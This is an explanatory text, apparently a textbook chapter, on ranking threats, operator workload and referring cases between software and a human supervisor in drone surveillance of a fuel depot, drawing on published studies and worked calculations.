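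Changing the proximity scale can reverse the ranking even when the weights stay the same. Suppose proximity falls evenly from 1 at the fence to 0 at 2,000 metres, so A scores 0.9 at 200 metres and B scores 0.4 at 1,200. If the scale is extended to 5,000 metres, A's proximity rises to 0.96 and B's to 0.76. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, B now ranks first by 0.78 to 0.66. If the software sets the scale by the farthest object on the screen, a boat appearing five kilometres away can reverse the ranking of A and B even though neither has moved.

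A reversal matters only if the supervisor has time to check just one of the two objects, or if the lower-ranked object falls below the threshold where the software removes it from the screen. The depot can test for this beforehand by varying each weight over a reasonable range and noting which objects cross that threshold.

### Who sets the weights

Weights reflect judgements about what matters, as well as facts about objects. A high weight on proximity favours quick warning of anything nearby, while a high weight on intent gives more priority to suspicious behaviour farther away. Hammond notes that the same object may deserve higher priority for one protected site than for another, depending on the site's mission and defences. A software engineer can calculate the effects of these choices but has no special authority to make them.

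Published systems leave the choice to different people. Naeem and colleagues let users adjust the weights and compare their effects in offline scenarios. Das has users set a "conflict level" between 0 for peacetime and 1 for full-scale war, which changes how the software classifies intent. Turning this setting up at the depot could raise a boat's threat level even though it has done nothing new. A warning of an attack may justify the higher setting, but the supervisor needs to know that the change came from a colleague's judgement, not a sensor.

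The depot's managers should set the weights before an emergency, with advice from the supervisors who will use them, and record their reasons. Whether a supervisor may change the weights during a shift is a separate decision about the display and the rules of use.

### A neural network trained on published scores

A trained network learns its weights from examples, which appears to remove the problem of choosing them. Taşdemir and Atan (2026), in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, trained one on 26 criteria, more than almost all the earlier studies they list used. In its best test, the network's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the labels it was trained to reproduce. The mean squared error was 0.0025, or a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

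Taşdemir and Atan collected the labels, which were threat scores for 223 targets, from the results tables of 56 earlier studies. The network therefore learned to reproduce the scores that other methods had produced, with no record of whether each aircraft went on to attack.

Before training, they also adjusted each target's published score by multiplying it by a weighted sum of the criteria and taking the square root. A target with a published score of 0.36 and a weighted sum of 0.64 would get a label of 0.48. The network received the same criteria as inputs, so it was partly learning a formula used to produce the labels, which makes a high correlation less surprising.

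The weights in that formula reflect how often earlier studies used each criterion. Distance appeared in 49 studies and got a weight of 0.133, about six times the 0.022 given to intent, which appeared in eight. But researchers may use distance often because radar measures it easily, and leave out intent because it is hard to assess. The number of studies that use a criterion is therefore weak evidence of how well it identifies an attacker.

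Most of the input values were also estimates. Of 5,798 values, only 1,552 came from the earlier studies, and Taşdemir and Atan estimated the other 4,246 (73%) from related data. Intent was available for only 26 targets. They say they took some values from targets with similar threat scores. If they did this for the test targets too, the inputs contained information about the answers, and the test results are too favourable.

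Taşdemir and Atan included a criterion that raises an object's threat level when information about it is missing, so that poorly observed targets would not be overlooked. Missing information is a good reason to look at an object again, but it is not evidence that the object is hostile. Because the software combines both in one score, the supervisor cannot tell from the score whether a boat is suspicious or was hidden behind a ferry.

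In a demonstration with five aircraft, the network gave scores of 0.730, 0.638, 0.632, 0.628 and 0.590. The second, third and fourth scores are within 0.010 of one another, a fifth of the network's typical error, so their order means very little. Eleven of the 26 inputs, including distance and intent, were blank for all five aircraft, and the software filled them in.

The study also found that 38 experts differed widely in how they ranked 20 types of target. Taşdemir and Atan summarised the rankings with averages and medians, but if half the experts rank a type first and half rank it last, the average puts it in the middle, where no expert ranked it. The study is reasonable evidence that a network can imitate published scoring methods when data are missing, but it does not establish that the network can recognise an attack. The researchers acknowledge that they have not fully tested the network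 on noisy real-time data and that its workings are a black box.

### When hostile objects are rare

Even a classifier with measured error rates can mislead a supervisor who ignores how rare hostile objects are. Suppose 2% of the objects near the depot are hostile. The software has a true positive rate of 95%, so it correctly calls 95% of hostile objects hostile, and a false positive rate of 5%, so it wrongly calls 5% of the others hostile. Among 1,000 objects, the results would be:

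| | Called hostile | Called harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Not hostile | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Only 19 of the 68 hostile calls are right, or about 28%, so the 95% is not the chance that a given alarm is right. The classifier is still useful because it raises the probability of hostility from 2% to about 28% for the objects it flags and lowers it to about 0.1% for the rest.

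With the same error rates, the same classifier's hostile calls are right less often when hostile objects are rarer. In the original depot scene, where two of the twelve objects are hostile, about 79% of its hostile calls would be right. If only one object in a thousand were hostile, less than 2% would be right. A system that worked well in an exercise with many staged intruders may therefore produce mostly false alarms on an ordinary night.

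A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If such a check had the same error rates and also classified the object as hostile, the probability that the object is hostile would rise from 28% to about 88%. Running the same software on the next video frame would raise it much less, because glare and similar causes of error last for many frames.

If hostile objects become ten times rarer in every category, each object's odds of being hostile fall by the same factor, so their order by probability stays the same. Some object always ranks first, even when all of them are harmless. Supervisors therefore need some indication of how dangerous the top object is, as well as its rank.

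### Four hard cases

When an airliner leaves its route to avoid a storm, it changes one of the cues that the navy personnel considered most important. Because it is large, fast and capable of great damage, it can top a list sorted by expected harm even if it is almost certainly harmless. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hostile and a possible harm of 1,000, its expected harm is 1. A small drone with a 30% chance of being hostile and a possible harm of 2 scores only 0.6. It makes sense to check the airliner first by calling air traffic control, but its rank is no reason to treat it as an enemy, the way a US warship's crew treated Iran Air Flight 655 when they shot it down in 1988.

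A friendly drone can be mistaken for a hostile one if its transponder, a radio that automatically answers an identification signal, fails. Suppose 98 of every 100 small aircraft near the depot belong to it, two are hostile, and one in a hundred friendly transponders fails. If hostile aircraft never give a correct reply, about one friendly and two hostile aircraft will be silent. Silence is strong evidence, raising the probability of hostility from 2% to about 67%, but about a third of the silent aircraft are still the depot's own. An unbroken track from the depot's launch pad would show that a silent drone is friendly, but a rule that considers only the transponder would not use it.

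A decoy can be very likely to belong to an enemy and still do no damage itself. Because it is built to look dangerous, the software may be working correctly when it ranks the decoy first. Three decoys that each take the supervisor 15 seconds use up 45 seconds of the two minutes available. Separate estimates of probability and harm would at least let the supervisor see that an object probably belongs to an enemy but that its possible damage is unknown, which a combined score of 0.8 does not show.

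The last case is a baker's van following two unidentified military lorries. Its speed and heading match theirs, and Roux and van Vuuren list the size and composition of an object's group among the factors for assessing its capability, so the lorries may raise the van's score. None of the scoring methods above includes the danger a response would pose to the van's driver. A threat level measures danger from an object, so the person deciding how to respond needs separate information about bystanders.

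### From a ranking to a recommended response

Recommending an action requires comparing possible actions, which a ranking of objects does not do. Roux and van Vuuren describe a system that gives the operator both a prioritised list and a set of proposed responses. South African doctrine requires the operator to send an order manually before anyone acts on a proposal to engage an aircraft. The software does calculations, flags suspicious behaviour or confirms the operator's own view.

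The probability needed to justify a response depends on the harm a mistake would do. Suppose a false alert does 1 unit of harm by disrupting the depot, and failing to alert the guards to a hostile object does 20. An alert is then worthwhile when the probability of hostility is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The classifier's hostile calls are right 28% of the time, so they easily justify an alert. If a mistaken action could injure someone and does 100 units of harm, the probability would have to exceed 83% for the same benefit of 20. One threat level should therefore not trigger both responses, and a second look that causes little disruption may be better than either.

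The software can deal with objects one at a time from the top of the list, or choose responses to all of them together. If only one drone is free to take a closer look, the first approach sends it to A or B, depending on the weights in the earlier example. The second could choose a route that lets the drone see both. But the second approach needs scores whose sizes are meaningful, not just their order, because it has to compare the value of checking one object at 0.6 with the value of checking two at 0.4.

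### Checking scores when attacks are rare

In *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework*, a thesis on ground-based air defence, Truter (2016) found no general framework in the literature for evaluating systems that rank threats and suggest responses. Many countries use such systems, but descriptions of how they work are usually confidential. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging a manufacturer's claims.

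One way to test the software is to compare its ratings with those of experienced people. Ratings from the rule-based program that Liebhaber and Feher describe had a correlation of 0.71 with those of 17 people who had worked in air defence at sea, so the two sets shared about half their variation. The reported significance level suggests that the comparison used only about ten data points. The program's ratings fell within the range of disagreement among the experts, which supports using it as a stand-in for an expert's judgement. But if the experts share a mistaken belief, a program that imitates them will repeat the mistake and still score well.

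In a simulation, the designers decide which objects are hostile, so the correct answers are known. Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms*, propose comparing methods by survivability, a measure of what survives an attack. This is closer to what a defender cares about than agreement with a formula. However, the outcome also depends on how the defence responds, so a good response can conceal a poor ranking. Another limitation is that simulated attackers behave as their designers expect. Das tests whether the software gives low threat levels to distant, slow aircraft and high ones to close, fast aircraft. This checks that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are right.

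Real traffic can test some parts of a score thoroughly. The depot can compare predicted and actual arrival times for every ferry and fishing boat. It can also measure how often the software calls harmless objects hostile. With 49 false alarms among 980 harmless objects, the underlying false alarm rate probably lies between about 4% and 7%. The share of hostile objects the software recognises is much less certain. If it recognises 19 of 20, the underlying recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. When only one object in 10,000 is hostile, the depot would have to observe about 200,000 objects to find 20 hostile ones.

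Staged intrusions can fill part of the gap, especially if the people playing intruders choose their own methods and the supervisor does not know when they will come. The depot should save the separate estimates of probability, harm and time for each object, because a combined score of 0.6 is difficult to prove wrong. An estimated 60% chance that an object is hostile can be checked against outcomes, since about six in ten of the objects given that estimate should turn out to be hostile.

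## Time pressure and the limits of one operator

An accurate ranking helps only if the supervisor has time to act on it. Adding drones at the depot would not give the supervisor more time, because they would find more objects and also need some of the supervisor's attention.

### Task load, utilisation, workload and awareness

Task load is the number of judgements an operator has to make in a fixed time. The depot's supervisor has to make twelve in two minutes, whoever is on shift.

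Utilisation is the share of time the operator spends busy, so it also depends on how fast they work. An experienced supervisor who needs five seconds per object would be busy for 60 of the 120 seconds, a utilisation of 50%. A newcomer who needs fifteen seconds per object would be busy the whole time and still leave four objects unjudged.

Workload is the mental effort the work demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about factors such as effort and frustration. They can also ask the operator side questions during the work, since slow answers suggest little spare capacity. Workload can be high even when utilisation looks low. A supervisor searching a crowded screen for one boat is working hard, but software that counts mouse clicks would record her as idle.

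Situation awareness means perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. A supervisor might notice that a boat has turned, understand that it is heading for the jetty, and predict that it will arrive in 80 seconds. A supervisor who misses the turn may feel no strain, so a low workload does not show that the supervisor knows what is happening.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

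The operator-to-vehicle ratio compares the number of people with the number of vehicles they control. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the Predator, a large US military drone, as needing a crew of three and a much larger support staff. Armed forces would like to reverse that ratio so that one person controls several vehicles.

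The ratio of operators to vehicles means little without a description of the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which navy personnel managed up to twelve simulated Tomahawk missiles, but a missile flies itself and never has to land. The depot's ratio is one operator to four drones, regardless of whether the drones find twelve objects or forty.

A common estimate of the limit, known as fan-out, uses two times. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long each intervention takes:

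fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 15, the fan-out is 60 / 15 + 1 = 5. In a 75-second cycle, the operator can give each of the five drones 15 seconds, and each drone works alone for the other 60.

This schedule keeps the operator busy 100% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that interactions should take up no more than 70%. Each drone in the example takes 20% of the operator's time (15 of every 75 seconds), so the maximum falls to three drones, which together take 60%.

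Several drones can also need the operator at once, so requests queue, and a small increase in the operator's workload can make the wait much longer. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the standard formula for a single queue gives the average wait as the average interaction time multiplied by u / (1 − u), where u is the utilisation. With interactions averaging 15 seconds, the average wait is 15 seconds at 50% utilisation, 35 seconds at 70% and 135 seconds at 90%.

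Switching attention also takes time, because the operator has to remember what each drone was doing and work out what has changed. If this takes 5 seconds, the interaction time rises to 20 seconds and the fan-out falls to 4. Displays can make switching harder. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-reality display for supervising drones. An early version automatically centred, rotated and zoomed the view to follow whichever drone the pilot selected. Pilots reached the drone's controls faster but complained that they lost their sense of the wider mission, so the researchers made the transition gentler.

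The longest waits may occur when a drone needs help and the operator hasn't noticed. Mitchell and colleagues add this time and the time spent in the queue to the bottom of the fraction. If the two together average 10 seconds, the fan-out becomes 60 / (20 + 10) + 1 = 3.

The corrected formula is hard to use for planning. Waits depend on the number of drones, which the formula is supposed to estimate, so the waits have to be measured in a trial first. A waiting drone also takes up none of the operator's time, so the extra term is in effect a penalty for poor service. The right size for that penalty depends on the mission. A minute's wait is harmless for a drone two minutes ahead of schedule but dangerous for one with ice on its wings. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the loss of a Predator over Bosnia in 1999 to icing that gave its operators more work than they could handle in time.

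### Four drones at four levels of automation

Mitchell and colleagues tested these ideas with 12 participants, who each supervised four simulated drones on a strike mission. The drones flew themselves along planned routes to 19 targets in 30 minutes, and participants had to keep them on schedule and respond to changes, such as a new danger area or a fault that forced a drone home. Each participant did one session with 7 such changes and another with 13, in random order. The researchers assigned three people to each level of automation:

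| Level | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed targets and deadlines in a table |
| Passive | Showed the same information on a coloured timeline |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested which deadlines to delay |
| Super active | Used the timeline and carried out routine weapon steps unless the operator vetoed them, with up to 30 seconds' notice |

With 13 changes instead of 7, participants scored lower on the mission, drones waited longer, and observers rated situation awareness lower. Participants also destroyed seven targets they had been told to leave alone, compared with one in the easier session.

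Lost awareness accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, while queues accounted for only 5% and 11%. This suggests that drones waited mainly because nobody had noticed they needed help, which faster controls would not fix. However, the researchers counted every wait that did not fit their definitions of the other two kinds as lost awareness. That could include waits where an operator knowingly put off helping a drone, so the true share may be lower.

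Waiting time caused by lost awareness also correlated at −0.89 with the mission score. Part of that correlation comes from the scoring, because a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting. The awareness ratings overlap with the results in the same way, since observers lowered them for missed targets. The researchers also tested awareness with direct questions but dropped them after the answers disagreed with the ratings.

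The effects of automation are less certain. The super active level had the least waiting, but the difference in mission scores between levels could plausibly be chance (p = 0.076). According to the report's summary, operators at this level destroyed more wrong targets, but there were only eight such errors in the whole experiment and no real evidence of a difference (p = 0.878).

Participants at the active level did worse than expected, and with 13 changes they scored significantly lower than those at the super active level. Mitchell and colleagues explain that the display led people to try to perfect the schedule of all four drones when they should have dealt with the next few minutes. The software's suggestions also sometimes created a new conflict when they solved an existing one.

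Planning ahead made sense in this simulation because a request to delay a deadline had about a 12% chance of approval if made one minute before the deadline and an 86% chance if made fifteen minutes before. But planning took attention away from drones that needed it immediately. Advice meant to prevent overload can therefore cause it if the operator has to study the advice while already busy.

The participants were students, trainee officers and serving military personnel. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated a military drone, and they had only 90 to 120 minutes of training. Experienced crews might handle more changes before their performance suffers. On the other hand, half-hour sessions are too short to test the effect of boredom during a night shift. Each level had three people, so one unusually skilled participant could change a group's average considerably. The comparison between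 7 and 13 changes is much stronger evidence than the comparison between levels because every participant experienced both numbers of changes.

### How often should software propose a new plan?

Automated planners can recalculate routes every few seconds, but a person who has to approve each plan cannot keep up. If comparing a new plan with the current one takes 20 seconds, a proposal every two minutes uses 17% of the operator's time. A proposal every 30 seconds uses 67%, just under the 70% limit.

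In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) simulated one operator supervising a mixed network of unmanned vehicles that used software to divide tasks and plan routes. The software prompted the operator to consider new plans at one of three rates. The operator could accept, reject or change a plan, or request one without a prompt. Rapid replanning raised the operator's workload, measured by utilisation, and worsened the whole system's performance.

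Operators who ignored the prompts and repeatedly asked for plans of their own increased their workload and used the vehicles less effectively. Those who worked with the planner performed better and tended to have video game experience. About 35% of participants found the planner frustrating, and some complained that its priorities did not match theirs.

The researchers set the prompting rates but could not assign people to cooperate, so cooperative operators may have done better partly because they were more skilled. The results also depend on who took part, because gaming experience played a role. Young gamers might cope with a rate that would overwhelm a depot's night staff, and a simulator that resembles a game may exaggerate the gamers' advantage.

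One remedy is to let operators choose the rate. Maere, Clare and Cummings tested this in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, and most operators changed the rate. With more replanning, the system destroyed more targets but tracked them less well, so the best rate depends on which task matters more. In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Real-time Replanning of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) found that the starting rate influenced the rates operators later chose. A depot that lets its supervisors adjust the rate therefore still needs to choose the default carefully.

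The software could propose a new plan only when the expected improvement justifies interrupting the supervisor, which may work better than proposing plans at fixed intervals. A plan that gets a camera to a boat three seconds sooner does not justify taking twenty seconds of the supervisor's attention, but one that responds to a drone's failure probably does.

Removing the person would avoid the interruptions, but it would also remove their guidance. In a search-and-track simulation by Cummings, How and colleagues, human guidance improved the performance of automated planners by up to 50%.

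### What time pressure does to judgement

People who are short of time look at less evidence. With a minute to assess a boat, the depot's supervisor might look at the camera image, read the track's history, call the boat by radio and ask the harbour office. If she has only ten seconds, she will probably look at just the image and the threat level. People in a hurry tend to favour whatever the screen displays most prominently, even if less visible evidence, such as a recent track swap, matters more.

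A supervisor who skips checks can have far weaker evidence for a decision than she realises. When hostile objects are rare, a hostile call without a second check is probably a false alarm. If she skips that check but acts as if she had done it, she treats the object as almost certainly hostile.

Time pressure also encourages people to accept the first adequate option, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Suppose the supervisor sees nets on the deck and decides that the boat is fishing. That explanation seems good enough, so she moves on without asking why a fishing boat is approaching the fuel jetty.

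These shortcuts are often sensible. If the supervisor spends fifteen seconds on each object and is right 95% of the time, she judges eight objects and gets 7.6 right on average. At ten seconds each, she can judge all twelve, and she gets more right overall as long as her accuracy stays above about 63%. But this comparison treats every object as equally important. Correctly dismissing two ferries does not make up for wrongly dismissing the hostile boat, so a supervisor should save time on the objects where a mistake would do little harm.

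A short deadline can hurt performance even when software handles most of the task. Mitchell and colleagues describe an experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which operators of four simulated drones had a limited time to veto the software's actions. Shorter limits raised workload and worsened performance. Earlier in that work, operators often carried out the software's proposal themselves before the time ran out. They may not have been evaluating the proposal properly, or they may not have trusted the software to carry it out, but in either case the option to veto did not ensure that they had considered using it.

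### Why automation can reduce workload and awareness together

An operator who chooses a drone's route has to look at the map, note the obstacles and remember the destination. If software chooses the route, the operator's workload falls, but her situation awareness may fall too because she no longer has to take in this information. This does little harm while the software is right, but when it fails, she has to reconstruct the situation with little time left. She may also be more prone to automation bias.

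Seeing the software's plan does not fully solve this. In a study by Roth and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues cite, operators could understand the plans that software made for several drones but not the reasons for them, so they could not judge how good a plan was or predict what would happen if they changed it.

The MIT experiment found a more complicated pattern than this argument predicts. Participants at the super active level received the highest ratings for understanding the current situation. But they answered side questions about as slowly as participants at the manual level, which suggests that they had little spare capacity even though the software did the routine work. Mitchell and colleagues think it took extra effort to follow events they were no longer directing. Participants in a half-hour test with a cash prize had more reason to keep up that effort than someone six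 hours into a quiet shift.

Operators can stay more involved by setting the goals while the software works out the details. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change how much weight a planner gave to different goals. Adjusting several goals improved operators' situation awareness and spare capacity but did not significantly change mission performance. Better awareness may still help in a failure that the test did not include.

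### Larger fleets in recent experiments

Xu and colleagues tested their display with six professional drone pilots, who supervised up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. Each pilot wore a headset that showed a three-dimensional miniature of the site, and could take manual control of one drone while the others continued on their own. The pilots maintained situation awareness with 5 to 10 drones. With more, they stopped following the whole fleet and mostly reacted to alerts.

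That change of strategy is reasonable if alerts catch every problem. At the depot they would not, because the swapped hostile boat produces no alert. A supervisor who only reacts to alerts would handle more drones but would always miss that boat.

The pilots were professionals, so these results are more relevant to real operators than a test on students would be, but six people are too few to establish a limit of ten drones. The simulated task was also easier than surveillance in several ways. The buildings stayed still, the team had planned the inspection in advance, and the drones resolved route conflicts and returned home on their own when their batteries ran low. The results therefore support the range of 5 to 10 drones more strongly for orderly inspections than for searches for intruders.

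The number of drones can also change during a mission as some fail and others join. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments with 34 participants in total. Each participant watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the participant reported its colour and rated the workload from 1 to 7.

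The previous clip affected how hard the next one felt. When the group shrank by two drones, participants tended to report a higher workload than when it had been the smaller size all along. When it grew by two, they tended to report the same workload or less, and accuracy hardly changed in either case. After changes of eight or more, the differences in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell when the group grew and rose when it shrank.

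Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger jumps would have larger effects on workload, but found the opposite. They interpret this as a mental reset caused by surprise, and suggest that designers add drones gradually but remove them in large groups. Following this advice would be premature because they proposed the explanation after seeing the results, the effects of small changes were modest, and they compared averages and standard errors without reporting significance tests.

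The study recruited members of the public online and did not require experience with drones. This matters less for a basic test of attention than for a test of tactical judgement. The seven-second clips are a bigger limitation because they cannot show how workload builds up over an hour. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often detect a missing drone automatically, and that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with unfamiliar problems.

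## Which targets the machine should refer to a person

A supervisor who can judge ten objects in two minutes cannot properly judge fifteen in that time, so the software needs a rule for which cases to refer to her. Sending her the objects with the highest threat levels can use up her time on cases the software would have got right without her.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) proposes referring the objects for which a person's judgement should most reduce the harm from mistakes. In its model, the software estimates the probability that each object in a batch is hostile. It then labels the object itself or refers it to a person, whose label is final. The person's accuracy falls as the software refers more objects.

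### The referral index

The model uses a penalty for each kind of mistake. In their experiment, Kaza and colleagues set the penalty at 8 for a false alarm and 12 for a miss, with none for a correct label or for the referral itself. If an object has a probability p of being hostile, the software's expected penalty is 8 × (1 − p) for calling it hostile and 12 × p for calling it harmless. The software chooses the label with the lower expected penalty, which is harmless when p is below 0.4 and hostile when p is above 0.4.

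The person's expected cost depends on her error rates at the current task load:

person's cost = 8 × (1 − p) × false positive rate + 12 × p × (1 − true positive rate)

The referral index is the software's cost minus the person's cost. A positive index means the person should do better than the software.

The total penalty for a batch is what the software would incur by labelling everything itself, minus the indices of the cases it refers. The penalty for labelling everything is fixed, so for any given number of referrals, the software should refer the cases with the highest indices. Choosing the number is harder, because each extra case makes the person less accurate on all the others. The software therefore repeats the calculation for every number it is allowed to refer and chooses the number that reduces the penalty most.

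### A batch of fifteen objects

The figures below are calculated from the paper's costs and rates and are not results of its experiments. The light-load figures use the paper's best-case rates for the person, 87% for true positives and 4.6% for false positives. The figures for fifteen cases use an assumed 12 seconds per case, so she finishes ten in two minutes. The other five get a random label, as unfinished cases did in the experiments, so her overall rates become about 75% and 20%.

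| Probability of being hostile | Software's cost | Index at a light load | Index with 15 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.17 | −1.05 |
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 3.96 | 2.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | −1.10 | −2.57 |

Referring the object at 0.4 is most valuable because either label the software could give it has a high expected loss. The object at 0.05 is worth referring only if the person has time to spare. The index for the object at 0.95 is negative even when she has nothing else to do.

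Suppose the batch has five objects at each of these probabilities:

| Objects referred | Expected cost of the batch |
|---|---|
| None | 29.0 |
| The five at 0.40 | 9.2 |
| The five at 0.40 and the five at 0.05 | 8.4 |
| All fifteen | 33.9 |

Referring every object to the supervisor is worse than referring none. Most of the benefit comes from referring the five uncertain objects. Referring the next five adds little, so a cautious manager might leave them out to give the supervisor some spare capacity.

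Much of the penalty for overload comes from the random labels, which Kaza and colleagues say they chose for convenience. If the software's own label applied to every case the person did not reach, referring all fifteen would cost 18.9 instead of 33.9. A depot therefore has to decide what happens to unanswered cases before it can calculate how many to refer.

### Two experiments with a simulated radar screen

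Kaza and colleagues tested the method with volunteers, who clicked on moving dots to see details such as speed, altitude and origin, then labelled each object hostile or non-hostile. The researchers gave the volunteers a decision tree, a chart of checks that leads to one label or the other. The best-case rates are for someone who follows this tree without mistakes.

The first experiment measured how accuracy changes with task load. The 28 participants each completed 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and the researchers kept the data from 18 of them. The 12-second model predicted the measured rates to within 0.1. That is a fairly loose fit, because lowering the true positive rate by 0.1 and raising the false positive rate by 0.1 would reduce the index at 0.4 by almost 1.

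The second experiment had 15 new participants, and the researchers kept 14 of them. It used 12 batches of 30 objects and compared two ways of choosing which objects in the same batch to refer to the person. One used the index and rarely referred more than nine objects. The other referred seven at random, a number calculated from the average accuracy of the software and the person. The software labelled the rest with a simpler tree, which had a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 18%.

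Referral by index had a lower average cost than random referral, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 25.6, p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). The average difference was nearly seven times its standard deviation across participants. Some of this consistency probably comes from the design, because the researchers prepared the batches in advance and the software's labels did not depend on the participant. The result is therefore stronger evidence about other people doing the same task than about other mixes of objects.

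Random referral is also easy to beat, since it ignores all the software's information about individual objects. In computer simulations with 25 combinations of costs and error rates, referral by index had at least 15% lower costs than random referral in all 25. A version that used the index but always referred the same number of cases did almost as well as the full method. This suggests that most of the gain comes from choosing the right cases, and that a depot could keep its supervisor's task load steady with little loss in performance.

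*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) reports a similar result for a different task, assigning robot failures to operators. Operators resolved 69% of failures in time when the failures were assigned at random, and 85% when an informed method assigned them.

### Who was left out, and what the people were doing

Kaza and colleagues excluded participants who completed less than 55% of their tasks, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment. Someone who worked steadily through every round and finished exactly 55% would have taken about 21 seconds per case, compared with 9 to 15 seconds in preliminary tests. Some of those excluded may have stopped trying, which would justify excluding them. But if they were just slow, the remaining data overstate how many cases an ordinary operator can handle.

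A person who takes 21 seconds per case would have about the same error rates with nine cases as the person who takes 12 seconds would have with fifteen. An index based on the faster person would refer too many cases to the slower one. The depot should measure each supervisor's rates, including those of the slow supervisors.

The decision tree limits what the experiments show about human judgement. Participants followed written instructions, and the researchers made the software less accurate by giving it a simplified version of the same tree. They say this could represent software with less information than the operator. Software with the same information, however, could follow the full tree itself, faster and without mistakes. The experiments therefore support the method of allocating cases, but do not show that a person at a real depot would recognise a hostile boat better than software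 would.

The volunteers could also rest between rounds, so fatigue had little effect. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) extends this kind of model by letting human accuracy change with the work done so far, and it sets a minimum and a maximum share of cases to refer.

### When the person cannot see the machine's assessment

Kaza and colleagues assume that the person judges each referred object without seeing the software's probability or considering why the software referred it. They justify this by the short time available. They also assume that the person's errors are unrelated to the software's, both among hostile objects and among harmless ones.

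That second assumption matters because the index sends people the cases that are hard for software, and these may be hard for people too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal, using only photographs that a program had been too uncertain to label. When participants could not see the program's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs where that prediction was correct, but on only 50.5% of those where it was wrong.

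If a depot supervisor's accuracy fell to 50% on uncertain objects, the index at 0.4 would drop from 3.96 to zero, and referring those objects would achieve nothing. The participants were members of the public looking at difficult photographs, so a trained supervisor might do much better. But a depot should measure accuracy on cases the software would refer, because a test on typical objects could make referral look more useful than it is.

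Knowing that a program has declined to decide can also change a person's answer. Bondi and colleagues found that participants were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the program had deferred to them, and 58.4% when told nothing. The researchers suggest that participants concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found that withholding a program's predictions could do harm. They studied 259 clinicians choosing treatments for patients with breathing failure. For the conditions the program tended to get wrong, clinicians working without it failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time. This rose to 42% when they were told that the program had withheld its prediction. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing prediction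 as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. A supervisor who made the same mistake would be more likely to dismiss a hostile boat because the software had referred it to her. However, the clinicians still saw predictions for the patient's other possible conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the withheld one.

The mix of referred cases matters as well as their number. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. When 90% of the pictures were smooth, participants recognised 62% of the smooth ones, compared with 72% when the two kinds were equally common. Similarly, when most were non-smooth, they recognised a smaller share of the non-smooth ones. Participants may have expected a more even mix and changed correct answers to match it.

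At the depot, where nearly all referred objects might be harmless, this effect would cause more false alarms. Earlier research on airport screening found instead that people miss dangerous objects because they are rare. It is therefore hard to predict which error would increase, but both findings are reasons to measure accuracy with a realistic mix of cases.

### Fixed confidence thresholds

A simpler rule refers any case in which the software's confidence in its own label is below a fixed threshold. This ignores the difference between false alarms and misses. The software is 90% confident in its label for an object with a 0.1 probability of being hostile, and equally confident for one with a 0.9 probability. With the paper's costs and a light load, the first has an index of 0.71 and the second −0.64, so only the first is worth referring.

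Setting separate lower and upper limits on the probability solves this problem for one task load. At a light load, the index is positive between about 0.03 and 0.83. With fifteen cases, this range shrinks to 0.15–0.68. A depot that keeps the wider range on a busy night will send the supervisor more cases when she has less time for each.

Fixed limits work better when cases can wait. Wildlife photographs, for example, don't need to be reviewed within two minutes. Bondi and colleagues estimated that referring 1% of them would reduce the human work from 302 hours a month to at most 3. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that balancing people's work over a month is different from balancing it each day, and sets a limit on cases for each period. For the depot, the period would be a few minutes.

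Neither a threshold nor the index detects a mistake made with high confidence. After a track swap, for example, the hostile boat might have a probability of 0.02, which gives it an index of −0.15 even at a light load.

### Random audits

A random audit can catch such a mistake because it does not depend on the software's confidence. If the depot checks one in twenty dismissed objects, the swapped boat has a 5% chance of being checked. That is poor protection for one night, but the checks also show how often the software's dismissals are wrong. If 1% are wrong, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Daytime staff can do these checks from recordings, so the supervisor need not spend time on them during an alert.

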